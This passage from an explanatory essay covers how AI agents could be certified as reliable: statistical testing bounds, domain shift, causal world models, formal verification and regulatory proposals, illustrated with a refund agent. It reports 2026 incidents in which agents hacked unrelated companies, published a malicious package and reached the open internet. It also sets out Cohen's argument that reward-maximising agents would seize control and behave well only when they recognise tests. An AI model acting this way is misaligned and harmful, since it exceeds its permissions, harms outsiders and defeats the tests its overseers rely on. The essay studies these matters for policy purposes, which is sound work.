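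Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, objected to readers who had taken a fixed numerical limit from the earlier paper. How much testing is feasible depends on the system and the money available. Cheaper computers had already made much longer simulated tests possible, so doubts had shifted to whether the test set-up and the grading could be trusted. These doubts apply strongly to software agents. A developer with enough computing power could run three million simulated refund conversations, but this would establish the resulting bound of one in a million only for simulated customers.

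### Kinds of case that the tests left out

The arithmetic is no protection against a test set that omits part of the real work. Suppose 2% of a shop's cases involve orders paid partly by gift card, the tests contained none, and the agent gets all of them wrong. On the other 98% it fails at most 0.1% of the time. Its overall failure rate could then be

0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 100% ≈ 2.1%

which is about twenty times the bound from 3,000 clean trials. A random sample of 3,000 real cases would almost certainly have included some gift-card orders, and the developer would have seen the agent fail. The omission is likely when people write the test cases themselves, as they do for most benchmarks.

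A developer who writes tests may work from a list of the kinds of case found in the shop's records. The list will be incomplete, but there is a way to estimate how much it misses, which Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking. The Good–Turing estimate of the share of future cases that belong to no kind seen so far is

*N*₁ / *n*

where *n* is the number of cases in the sample and *N*₁ is the number of kinds that appeared exactly once.

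This works because a case removed at random from the sample stands in for the next one to arrive. Its kind is missing from the rest only if that kind appeared only once in the whole sample, and the chance of picking such a case is *N*₁/*n*.

For example, suppose a shop has 200 rare kinds of case, each making up one case in 10,000, or 2% of the work in total. In 3,000 records, about 44 of these kinds should appear exactly once, so the estimated share of work from kinds not yet seen is 44/3,000, or about 1.5%. The true share is also about 1.5%. An agent that passes tests on every kind in the records could still fail in roughly one case in 70.

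If the developer instead runs the agent on randomly drawn cases, the rule of three already accounts for rare kinds, because they turn up in proportion to their frequency. But someone then has to work out the right answer for thousands of untidy real cases. The Good–Turing estimate requires only that someone sort the cases into kinds, but it depends on how finely they do so. *N*₁ will be very large if every new combination of product, complaint and payment method counts as a new kind, and zero if every case counts as "a refund request".

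The estimate also assumes that future cases come from the same source as past ones. It can show that the shop's present customers will bring some surprises, but it can't account for the warehouse's decision to mark returned parcels as "delivered", since no earlier record reflects it. Fraud also breaks the assumption, because people who discover a kind of claim that the agent always pays will submit more such claims.

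### Moving to another environment

Once the source of cases changes, a guarantee has to account for how different the two environments are. The best-known result of this kind comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns classifiers, which give one answer to each input. A simple example is a program that labels refund claims "pay" or "refuse". Its developer tests it at one shop, the source *S*, and wants to use it at another, the target *T*. If *h* is the program's rule for deciding, then

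*ε*_T(*h*) ≤ *ε*_S(*h*) + ½*d*(*S*, *T*) + *λ*

The left side is the error rate at the new shop, which the developer wants to know, and the first term on the right is the error rate at the old shop, which the developer can measure.

The second term, half of the divergence *d*, measures how much the two shops' claims differ in ways that matter to rules of this type. For any two rules the program could have learned, the fraction of claims on which they disagree may differ between the shops. Half the divergence is the largest such difference over all pairs of rules. To estimate it, the developer needs claims from the new shop but doesn't need to know which ones deserve a refund.

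The last term, *λ*, is the lowest combined error that any single rule could achieve at the two shops, so it is small if one rule would work well at both. To measure it, the developer would need claims from the new shop together with the correct decisions, which are not available before release. *A theory of learning from different domains* therefore assumes that some rule works well at both shops.

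Call the best shared rule *h*\*. At the new shop, *h* can be wrong only where *h*\* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at the new shop at most ½*d* more often than at the old one. At the old shop they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their error rates. Adding these up gives the bound. With a measured error of 1%, a ½*d* of 5% and a *λ* of 2%, the error at the new shop is at most 8%.

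The unmeasurable term can be the important one. Suppose the two shops receive identical claims, but one accepts returns for 30 days and the other for 45, and the program does not see the policy. The divergence is zero, but if 4% of claims arrive between day 31 and day 45, every possible rule gets those claims wrong at one shop or the other, so *λ* is at least 4%. Similarly, with the warehouse's new label, a sample of new records might show that "delivered" had become more common, but not that it now sometimes called for a refund.

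*Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a related bound that separates these two problems more clearly. One term measures how much the inputs have changed, as when customers return more unwanted gifts in January. Another measures how much the right answers for the same inputs have changed, as when the returns policy changes. A third covers the error from learning on a limited number of examples.

Bounds are harder to prove for agents than for classifiers, mainly because an agent's actions affect what it sees next, so a proof has to compare whole histories. Small differences between environments then compound, as errors do in a long task. If the new shop's tools and customers respond differently in 1% of cases at each step, up to 39% of histories can differ after 50 steps.

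Collecting data is also riskier for an agent than for a classifier. A developer can copy a new shop's claims and feed them to a classifier without affecting anyone, but to see how the shop's payment tool responds to an agent, the developer must let the agent use it or trust a simulation. The bound is loosest for flexible models, because the more rules a model could have learned, the easier it is to find two that disagree much more in one environment than in the other. For a large language model, the second term may therefore be close to its maximum. An assessor cannot certify an agent from a bound near 100%, even though the agent may still work in the new environment.

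### Many environments from one source

A provider that sells one agent to many shops can use a different kind of guarantee, in which each shop counts as a single trial. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018) developed this guarantee for robots in *PAC-Bayes Control*. They treated each example environment as one data point and derived an upper limit on how badly a robot would perform on average in new environments. They applied the method to obstacle avoidance and grasping in simulation, and flew a small drone through different obstacle courses.

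The name PAC-Bayes combines "probably approximately correct", meaning that the bound holds with high probability, with a Bayesian idea, a starting preference that the data then revise. The developer chooses a random mixture of policies *P*₀ before seeing the example environments, and training turns it into another mixture *P*. If costs lie between 0 and 1, a standard form of the bound for *N* environments and a permitted error probability *δ* is

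average cost in new environments ≤ average cost in the examples + √[(KL(*P*, *P*₀) + ln(2√*N*/*δ*)) / 2*N*]

KL measures how far training moved the mixture from its starting point. It penalizes fitting the examples closely, because a policy that changed a lot to fit them may have succeeded because of their peculiarities.

The penalty is large when there are few environments. With 100 shops, 95% confidence and a KL of 10, it is 0.28, so an agent that failed in 2% of cases at the example shops could be certified only for a failure rate below 30%. With 10,000 shops, the penalty falls to 0.03. Extra conversations at the same shops do not increase *N*. If a finished agent works well in all of 30 new shops chosen at random, the rule of three can be applied instead, but the agent may still not work in up to about 10% of shops.

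The guarantee requires that new environments come from the same source as the examples. A "novel" environment here means a new member of a familiar group, such as another arrangement of obstacles. A provider that tested its agent at British clothing shops would have no guarantee for German electronics shops. The example environments must also be independent of each other, but shops often share a payment company, and a change to that company's software affects them all on the same day. The bound applies to average performance, so it permits an agent that works almost everywhere but fails disastrously in a few places.

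### What a robust agent must know

All of these guarantees require some link between the tested conditions and the later ones. Another approach is to identify what an agent would need to know to cope with many changes, and then look for that knowledge in the agent.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent can adapt to a large enough set of changes only if it has learned a causal model of its environment. A causal model records which facts influence which others, and how strongly, so it can be used to predict what happens when somebody changes one of them. A refund agent with such a model could predict that sending a parcel back changes its tracking record, but that editing the record does not move the parcel.

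The theorem concerns an agent that makes a single decision. A change in the environment can replace the value of any fact with a function of that value alone. The warehouse's new practice, for example, turns "returned" into "delivered" on every record. Changes can also be mixed, each happening with a certain probability. Suppose an agent makes the best possible decision under every such mixture. Then, in almost all decision tasks, an observer who knows what each outcome is worth can use the agent's decisions alone to reconstruct the full causal model of everything that affects the outcome. If the agent's decisions fall slightly short of the best, the observer gets an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to the shortfall.

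The argument relies on finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose the agent must pay or refuse a claim, a correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and the observer wants to know the probability *p* that a customer has the goods. The observer tells the agent that, with probability *q*, somebody has forced the record to read "delivered" and left everything else alone. Otherwise, the record also reads "delivered" but the customer certainly does not have the goods. Refusing is now correct with probability *qp*, and paying with probability 1 − *qp*. The best agent switches from paying to refusing when *qp* reaches one half, so

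*p* = 1 / (2*q*)

If the agent switches at *q* = 0.625, then *p*, the proportion of customers who have their goods, must be 0.8. The observer can work this out without inspecting any parcels.

Next, the observer repeats the experiment with the record forced to read "lost". If *p* is still 0.8, the record does not affect the parcel's location. Repeating this for every fact produces the whole causal network. Richens and Everitt tried the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden facts, to measure how errors in the recovered model depended on the quality of the agent's decisions.

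For certification, the result is more useful for rejecting an agent than for approving one. If an assessor finds that an agent has a wrong causal model of refunds, the agent can't be robust to all these changes. But finding the right model doesn't prove that the agent is robust, because it may fail to use that model. Richens and Everitt also proved that a good causal model is enough to work out good decisions, but this is about what someone could calculate from the model, not what a given agent will do. In the hacking exercises, Mythos 5 often gave correct answers about whom an attack would harm and carried on with the attack.

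The theorem also assumes what an assessor wants to establish, that the agent performs well under every mixture of changes. An assessor who could check that would not need the theorem. The theorem further assumes that the agent is told what has changed. This strengthens the result about what an agent must know, since anything needed to handle an announced change is also needed to handle an unannounced one. But nobody tells the refund agent about the warehouse's new label, and a perfect model of how parcels and records used to work would not reveal it. The theorem does not cover changes that add an entirely new fact to the environment.

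Another restriction is that the agent's decision must not alter the facts that determine the outcome, which rules out most of what agents do. Richens and Everitt expected that they could remove it. A follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (2025), covers agents that pursue goals over many steps in environments they can fully observe. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends the results to agents that act partly at random, do well only on average, and cannot fully observe their environment.

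Nayebi had the agent place bets, such as whether an action will lead to a given result more than *k* times in *n* attempts. An agent that rarely bets wrongly must have information equivalent to the transition probabilities, and the longer the series of attempts, the more precise that information must be. If part of the environment is hidden, an observer can no longer recover the environment's rules from the agent's bets, but the agent must still remember enough to distinguish any two histories that call for clearly different bets. For example, a refund agent that reliably knows whether a "pending" payment went through must remember whether it has already looked up the order's refunds.

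Nayebi also points out that such theorems cannot show that an agent makes distinctions its tasks never test. If no task requires the agent to tell "delivered to the customer" from "delivered to the warehouse", it can score perfectly while treating them as the same.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training method that depends only on feedback about an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. This limits what an assessor can learn by asking an agent what it knows. Because of goal misgeneralisation, the agent may instead learn to give answers that its evaluators would accept, which can differ from honest ones where the evaluators can't check the facts. Such a training method could still produce honest agents most of the time, and the theorem doesn't cover methods that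 examine an agent's internal workings.

### A proposed certificate with a number on it

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that regulators certify AI systems statistically, in two stages. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate and describes the range of inputs to which it applies. Then the developer tests the system and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate. The system passes if this bound is no higher than the authority's limit.

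It helps to separate estimating an agent's error rate from deciding what rate is acceptable. Engineers can estimate how often a refund agent makes mistakes, but they have no special authority to decide how many wrongly refused customers are acceptable. Publishing the limit also lets others repeat the test and show that the certificate was wrong, which is difficult when a certificate is based on documents about the developer's procedures.

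The testing method works on systems whose inner workings are secret. It takes an input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies, for example by simulating glare or a scratched lens. For each copy, it records the highest confidence score the system gave to any wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, perhaps after a mathematical adjustment, the curve gives the probability that a random alteration causes an error. The method then averages this probability over many inputs and uses Hoeffding's inequality to add a margin for sampling error.

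Their example is a car's emergency braking system, with a limit of one failure in a billion hours. Levy and Perl note that the formula lets a developer calculate the necessary sample size in advance, but they do not give the figure. For a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, it is

*n* = ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

photographs. At a million per second, the test would take about 73,000 years. The limit is also a rate per hour, while the test measures a rate per image, so someone would have to convert one into the other. The example includes no measured failure rate, and Levy and Perl say that a full validation would require a real deployed system.

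Part of the problem is the choice of formula. With Hoeffding's inequality, the number of samples needed grows with the square of the precision, whereas with the rule of three it grows only in proportion. To show at 99% confidence that a refund agent fails in fewer than one case in 1,000, a tester would need 2.3 million cases using Hoeffding's inequality, but about 4,600 trials with no failures would be enough. The proposal is workable for a limit of this size if a regulator chooses a more efficient test.

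Using the bell curve to estimate extremely rare errors is risky too, because no realistic sample can confirm its shape that far from the centre. For language models, the scores often do not fit the curve. In one comparison that Levy and Perl cite, the method estimated a language model's robustness to typing errors at 94.44%, when the exact figure was 94.61%. The estimate is close, but the difference of 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times larger than one in a billion. When the scores do not fit, the formal guarantee no longer holds, and the developer must narrow the range of inputs or test every possibility.

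If the authority's description covers only card payments and omits gift-card orders, the agent can pass without cheating and still fail in 2% of the shop's cases. Levy and Perl acknowledge that a badly chosen range could lead to a certificate for the wrong thing. Their exposure weights, which count each type of disturbance by how often it occurs, would help with gift cards only if somebody listed them, because an unlisted disturbance has no weight.

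The certificate also does not cover a change of environment. Levy and Perl state that the certified rate no longer holds if conditions shift materially from those of the test, and they suggest a monitor that detects such shifts and switches the system to a safe fallback. This is reasonable for a camera in heavy snow, because its images would look different from any in the test. At the shop, however, the monitor would not detect a shift, because the records would still have the usual format and contain the usual word "delivered".

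### What a formal proof adds

Testing covers a sample of cases, while formal verification proves mathematically that a system has some property in every case that a precise description allows, including cases so rare that no test would find them. Levy and Perl describe how researchers verified exact safety properties of a neural network for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Such proofs require access to the network's internal numbers, and the computation can grow very quickly with the network's size. Levy and Perl put the practical limit at a few thousand neurons, far below the size of a language model.

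Proving something about the ordinary software around an agent's model is more practical. A shop could route the agent's refunds through a small program that adds up all refunds on an order and blocks any payment that would take the total above the purchase price. A developer could prove that no sequence of requests gets past this limit. Unlike the statistical bounds, the proof would hold whatever the model wrote, even if the model had the wrong goal, acted as if it were in a simulation or was following instructions planted by a fraudster.

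The developer still has to choose the right property to prove. A limit on refunds does not limit vouchers, so the agent could give away more than the price of the order. The program also would not stop the agent from wrongly refusing a claim. Proving that every valid claim is paid would require a formal definition of a valid claim, including what counts as broken and whether a customer is telling the truth.

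A proof also needs a model of the environment, because whether a payment is safe depends on what the payment company does with it. A proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Littlewood and Strigini considered this a more basic problem than mistakes in the proof itself, which should become less common as techniques improve. Builders of physical structures allow for such mismatches by making things stronger than the calculations require, but software usually has no equivalent safety margin.

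Suppose the payment tool works in pence, and the shop's program correctly compares each request with the price in pence. The agent enters 4,000 to refund a £40 kettle, and the program approves it. If the payment company has started reading the number as pounds, the customer receives £4,000. Every step of the proof is still valid, but its description of the payment tool is now false.

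## Why has this become a concern for regulators?

A shop that buys a refund agent could decide for itself how much testing it wants, as it does with its accounting software. Governments usually leave such decisions to buyers and sellers. A rule that demands evidence before release therefore needs a justification, especially since no test or proof covers conditions that nobody has described. The case for public rules rests on five premises:

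1. Product approval assumes a product with fixed limits and a stated use, and an agent may have neither.
2. Deployers choose much of an agent's environment after approval, and the agent's own actions change it further.
3. An agent can harm people who never agreed to deal with it.
4. Buyers cannot check an agent's robustness themselves.
5. One model runs in many places, so one weakness can cause failures everywhere at once.

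If all five premises are true, ordinary product approval is poorly suited to AI agents, and the market will not correct the problem by itself. Each premise can be disputed, and critics of approval before release propose other ways of handling the risk.

### A product without fixed limits

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, treats AI systems like ordinary products. Product approval works well for a kettle because the maker states what it is for, a laboratory tests it in that use, and the kettle people use at home is the same as the one tested. The Act's rules similarly depend on an AI system having clear limits when it goes on sale, on its risks staying fairly stable afterwards, and on each duty belonging to an identifiable company. Gardhouse and colleagues call this artefact-centred governance and think it fails for agents, whose risks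 depend on their tools, permissions and surroundings.

All of these can change while the model stays the same. A provider might sell a shop an assistant that only answers questions about orders. The shop might later connect it to the payment service, then let it email suppliers. Each change increases the damage the assistant could do, but a rule tied to the model or its original purpose may not require a new check. An agent can also expand its own environment, as models did in 2026 when they reached the open internet during hacking exercises.

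These two premises apply most to general-purpose agents, since an assessor can list the limits of a narrow agent, such as one that handles refunds. The criticism is also an argument against some kinds of certification. If risk depends on an agent's tools and permissions, a certificate for the model alone is weak evidence of what will happen at any particular shop.

Regulators could instead set rules for how AI systems are used, not for the systems themselves. For example, the law can require a shop to refund faulty goods whether a clerk or an AI agent handles the claim. Such rules don't need to define an agent, courts already know how to apply them, and they don't go out of date when the technology changes. Gardhouse and colleagues recommend looking to contract law, financial regulation and tort law, which covers compensation for harm.

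A general-purpose agent can move from one use to another. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of a legal agent that analyses leases and, once a dispute reaches court, does something close to weighing evidence for a judge. They also cite a study of 106 uses of AI, nearly 40% of which could not be clearly placed in the AI Act's risk categories. Even where the rules are clear, as when a law on refunds defines which outcomes are illegal, a shop still has to find out whether its agent will produce those outcomes.

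Responsibility is also hard to assign. One company trains the model, another builds the agent, the shop chooses the permissions, and a payment company runs the tool that moves the money. Gardhouse and colleagues call this a "many-hands problem", in which nobody fully sees the risks or is fully responsible for them. The model's provider can't foresee every tool the agent will use, and the shop can't see how the model was trained. The payment company falls outside the AI Act's main categories, even though a change in how its tool reads an amount could make every refund wrong.

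In industries with long supply chains, the law often makes one company responsible for the finished product. For an AI agent, the deployer is an obvious choice because it controls the agent's permissions, but it usually knows the least about the model. Gardhouse and colleagues note that US software suppliers have sometimes pushed risk management onto users who had little practical control over the risk.

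### Harm to people outside the bargain

A shop that loses money because of a faulty agent can complain or change supplier. But the agent can also harm the shop's customers, who did not choose the agent, and people who chose neither the agent nor the shop. During the 2026 exercises, agents broke into companies that had no connection with the tests.

A buyer may even profit from behaviour that harms others. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, where adaptive pricing programs much simpler than today's agents colluded to raise margins at drivers' expense. The station owners had no reason to complain, so pressure from buyers would not have corrected the problem.

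A government could respond by making companies pay for harm after it happens. Liability has an advantage in unforeseen conditions because nobody has to list them beforehand, and a court can examine what went wrong once the facts are known. Companies whose agents do no harm pay nothing, and the company that knows most about an agent has a reason to look for dangers that no official has thought of.

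This incentive depends on the company expecting to pay for the damage. In a hypothetical case, an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing £100,000 of damage to outsiders. If the company always had to pay, its expected cost would be £1,000 a year, so a safeguard that removes the risk for £500 would be worth buying. If only one victim in five discovered the cause and sued, the expected cost would fall to £200, and the safeguard would cost the company more than it saves.

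Victims of AI agents may often not discover what caused the harm, or even that it happened, as was the case with two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into. Victims who do notice must still show what caused the damage, and Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the evidence may be spread among the companies that supplied the model, the tools and the settings. A company also can't pay more than it owns, so one with £1 million in assets has little more reason to prevent a £50 million loss than a £1 million one.

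Liability therefore works well for frequent, visible and moderate harm, such as wrong refunds. For hidden or very large harm, it needs support from rules that apply in advance, such as requirements to record what an agent did and to carry insurance.

### What buyers can find out

A shop might need thousands of trials to check its agent, and would have to repeat them whenever the provider replaced the model. Thousands of shops would do much the same work. The provider could spare them this work by publishing its results, but Gardhouse and colleagues warn that the provider may report good performance across many tasks with only general caveats, and that buyers have few ways to demand more.

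The premise that buyers cannot easily check an agent themselves is weaker for large buyers such as banks, which can employ their own testers. Small buyers could jointly pay a private laboratory to test for them. The difficulty of checking is therefore a clearer reason to publish comparable test results than to require government approval.

A certificate could even leave a shop worse off if it made the shop trust the agent too much. For example, an uncertified agent might make 50 wrong refunds in 10,000 cases, with an employee who reviews its decisions catching 40 of them. If the shop then buys a certified agent that makes only 25 wrong refunds in the same number of cases, and dismisses the reviewer, the number that reach customers rises from 10 to 25. An assessor could make human review a condition of the certificate, but that helps only if the shop reads and follows the conditions.

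Other critics of approval in advance would rather learn through gradual release, because unforeseen conditions appear in use. A provider might learn more from a month in ten real shops than from another year of simulations. It could start with small refunds and expand only if the results were good. A long approval process would delay this evidence. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025) supports part of this argument. It counts reliability problems among the risks that already cause harm and says that the evidence on loss of control is only partial. It argues that expert disagreement about such risks should prompt policymakers to find ways of producing evidence faster.

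Gradual release suits harm that is small, quickly visible and reversible, as a wrong refund usually is. It does not suit harm like that from the malicious package Claude Mythos 5 published, which other systems had installed before it was removed. Someone must also have the authority to stop expanding the release when the results are bad, and the provider has a financial reason to continue. A regulator could instead require release in stages and set the conditions for each new stage.

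### One weakness in many places

When many shops use the same model, their systems can fail at the same time. If 1,000 shops have refund systems that each have a 1% chance of failing on any day, and the causes are unrelated, about ten systems fail each day. But if the systems share one weakness, there may be no failures for 99 days and then 1,000 on the hundredth. The average is the same, but a payment company that can handle ten failures a day may be overwhelmed by 1,000.

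Sharing a model also has advantages. A shop that handles 100 cases a day would take nearly three years to see a fault that appears once in 100,000 cases, but 1,000 such shops would together see it about once a day. The provider could then fix it for everyone in one update. Shops also use different tools and policies, so a weakness in the model may cause trouble in only some of them. Sharing a model is a reason for concern about sudden, widespread failure, but it does not show that shared models fail more often overall.

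Resilience means preparing to limit and repair harm whatever its cause. A shop can cap each day's refunds, keep employees who can process claims by hand, and arrange for its bank to reverse payments. It can do all this without predicting that the warehouse will change the meaning of "delivered". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make resilience central to their policy proposals in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would give institutions time to adapt. They also warn that restricting advanced AI to a few approved developers would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

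Events in 2026 give this view some support. A software maintainer refused an agent's malicious code, a spam filter caught the false tip to the Philadelphia police, and the registry PyPI quickly removed the malicious package. These outside barriers worked, at least partly, where the testers' own precautions had failed. But nobody had built them to stop agents, and a maintainer who faces hundreds of persistent fake contributors may eventually accept one.

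Institutions may also have less time than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) describes pressure from users to give agents more access, because an agent is more useful when it can read emails and texts. A shop will readily pay for a cap that protects its own money but has less reason to pay for safeguards that protect strangers, so resilience may need its own public rules.

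### Agents that may be impossible to test safely

All these proposals assume that somebody can learn about an agent by observing it. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that this would be unsafe or uninformative for some future agents. The paper is about long-term planning agents, which choose between plans according to how well each serves a goal over a long period. Its main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward for good results.

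People who control such an agent's reward can withhold it, so a sufficiently capable agent that really maximised its reward would do better by taking control of the reward and stopping anyone from interfering. In a September 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, a US policy organisation, Cohen explained that even then the agent would always have a reason to spend more energy and resources on reducing the chance of an interruption, because that chance never falls to zero.

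A test that gave such an agent a real opportunity to escape control might let it escape. A fake opportunity is safe, but the test would not work if the agent recognised it as a test (evaluation awareness), because the agent would then have a reason to behave well until release.

The effect on the evidence can be calculated. Let *P* be the probability, before testing, that an agent is dangerous, and *r* the probability that a dangerous agent recognises the test and behaves well. If safe agents always pass and dangerous ones fail whenever they don't recognise the test, the probability that an agent is dangerous after it has passed is

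*Pr* / (*Pr* + 1 − *P*)

If the probability of danger before the test, *P*, is 20% and the chance that a dangerous agent recognises the test, *r*, is 10%, a pass lowers the probability of danger to about 2%. If *r* is 90%, a pass lowers it only to about 18%. If a dangerous agent always recognises the test, a pass leaves the probability at 20%.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that the rules should be relaxed once researchers can verify that such an agent would be safe.

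A first reply is that real agents may not maximise reward in this way. Language models learn mainly by imitating human text, and in 2024 Cohen called them reinforcement learners, but "not very strong ones". Developers have since trained them with much more trial and error, yet the behaviour seen in 2026 differed from what the theory predicts. The agents broke rules to finish their tasks, and one of Anthropic's research models consistently gave up when it had a working command for doing so. This evidence comes from today's models, though, and Cohen's argument is about more capable ones.

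Cohen said that a testing method could work for years and still be useless for agents that recognise it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra usually recognised AISI's simulations, which suggests that this is no longer a remote concern. Defenders of testing can point out that tests revealed dangerous behaviour in 2026, once somebody had built the right ones, but Cohen expected early successes of this kind.

Deciding which agents the ban should cover is also hard. Cohen suggested a limit on the computing power used in training, and accepted that it would stop some harmless systems. Osogami's *Position* (2025) argues that regulators should look instead at how long a sequence of actions an agent carries out autonomously, because much of an agent's ability now comes from computation after training. Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate people, reasoning that they would act no more capably than the people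 they copy. But *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a later paper that Cohen co-wrote, argues that even an imitator could surpass people by running as many copies that communicate very quickly.

Some evidence about an agent does not depend on how it behaves in a test. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) describes a proposal by Boddy and Joseph to measure a model's agency from its internal activity. Regulators could then cap that agency, and insurers could base premiums on it. Cohen has proposed relying on the agent's design. The agent works with a person in a sealed room and pursues only reward received before the door opens, so it gains nothing from influencing the outside world. Cohen concedes that such an agent would be inconvenient for many businesses.

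An authority could still use testing to certify a refund agent that has a few tools and a cap on payments, since such an agent has little opportunity to escape control. But if Cohen and colleagues are right, the authority must not certify the most capable agents the same way.

### From warnings to proposals in 2026

In June 2026, the US government froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order. The company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call".

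On July 14, Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body for the most advanced models. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. TechRadar reports that approval could become mandatory in the United States if the system worked. Semafor adds that the leading developers could coordinate a slowdown if the body found major risks.

By September, according to Axios, Congress was considering several bills, including a Stop Rogue AI Act and a permanent ban on superintelligence. At a summit in Dublin on October 14, Hassabis called the year's incidents "early warning shots" and said larger ones could follow within a year or two, according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026). He also said developers should probably test new models first in isolated, offline environments, CR Hoy's *La IA podría causar "incidentes graves" en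 uno o dos años* (2026) reports.

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technology, blamed competition and said none of the companies seemed to be spending enough time and resources on testing. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked for "real and effective safety standards" like those in other industries, and for "safety brakes" that let users slow or stop a system.

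These statements show that leading companies now accept some public control, but they are weak evidence that every agent should be certified. The companies were responding mostly to hacking incidents, and Hassabis's proposed tests focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, so a model could pass them and still misread a delivery record. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) is more relevant to unfamiliar environments. Its ten principles for agents include giving them only the permissions they need, validating them before deployment, and monitoring them afterwards, with the ability to interrupt them.

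### Who would judge the evidence?

Hassabis's standards body would get most of its funding from industry and work under federal oversight. In *Fortune* on July 21, Kahn (2026) compares it to FINRA, which supervises US securities brokers, and reports growing support for the idea. Others would give the job to governments. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* notes that the US government has asked developers to submit models a month before release, that Britain tests models through its own institute, and that China wants a global organisation open to all countries.

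The main argument for industry money is that governments struggle to hire experts. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office had about 125 employees in late 2025, spread over six units with many other duties. METR, an independent organisation that tests advanced models, employed 30 people for one class of risk alone. They also compared annual base pay for technical staff:

| Employer | Base pay (US dollars) |
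|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 52,000–109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 126,000–175,000 |
| METR | 200,000–340,000 |
| Leading AI companies in Europe | 241,000–422,000 |

The British figures show that a government can pay much more than the EU does and still pay less than the companies. A body funded by developers could probably pay better, but its examiners would depend on the companies they examine. In *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, Marcus welcomes the proposal but criticises existing US testing because it is not transparent, independent, broad or compulsory.

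Industry control also strengthens the charge that certification entrenches large companies. If approval costs £200,000 per release, a provider with 10,000 shops pays £20 per shop, while one with 100 shops pays £2,000. Hassabis expects the label "frontier" to become a "prestige kind of asset", which would further benefit companies that have it. Lawmakers can exempt small developers, as California and New York do by aiming their laws at large ones, but Gardhouse and colleagues object that a small company can also build or deploy a highly capable agent. Matching the depth of testing to what an agent is allowed to do would avoid both problems. A small provider's agent that can refund up to £100 would then need a cheaper examination than an agent with access to a whole company's accounts.

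Even a well-paid and independent examiner has to decide what counts as a correct action. For a refund, the shop's policy often settles this. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a harder case, in which an agent allocates scarce housing assistance and must balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. Whoever sets the criteria for judging that agent helps decide how to weigh those goals, and therefore who gets housing.

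## What do current rules require?

The law has not yet set criteria that an examiner could apply to most agents. The European Union has the most detailed binding rules, but it has postponed the ones on robustness. The US government relies mainly on companies' promises while Congress considers competing bills. Singapore and Australia have published voluntary guidance.

### Which agents the AI Act counts as high-risk

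The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes two ways a system can qualify. A system is high-risk if it is a product that already needs outside approval under EU safety law, or if it helps to keep such a product safe. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose is on a list of uses in eight areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

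The intended purpose is the use the provider has in mind, including its specific context and conditions. The provider states it in the instructions, the sales material and the technical documentation. The intended purpose is the Act's closest concept to an operating envelope. A refund agent's intended purpose might be to settle claims of up to £200 from customers of one online shop who write in English.

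The Act also requires providers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use outside the intended purpose that the provider could expect from ordinary human behaviour or from contact with other systems, including other AI systems. An employee using the refund agent to answer a threat of legal action is foreseeable misuse. A customer's own agent resubmitting a refused claim every few seconds probably is too. But the concept does not cover the warehouse that starts to mark returned parcels as "delivered", because the warehouse isn't misusing the agent.

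Refunds are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so its robustness rules do not apply to the refund agent. The agent's provider must make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system, but does not have to show that the agent handles their claims correctly.

This would change if the shop let the agent decide which customers may pay in instalments, because the list includes judging people's creditworthiness. A company that gives a system a high-risk purpose legally becomes its provider, with a provider's duties, so the shop would have to assess an agent somebody else built. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a 2026 amendment meant to help such companies. The original provider must hand over technical documentation, explain the system's known limitations and ways of failing, and give access for testing. It is exempt from these duties if it has clearly stated that nobody may turn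 its system into a high-risk one.

General-purpose agents are harder to classify because their providers may not name any particular use. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly rules out high-risk uses in all the relevant material. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the rest of the material showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

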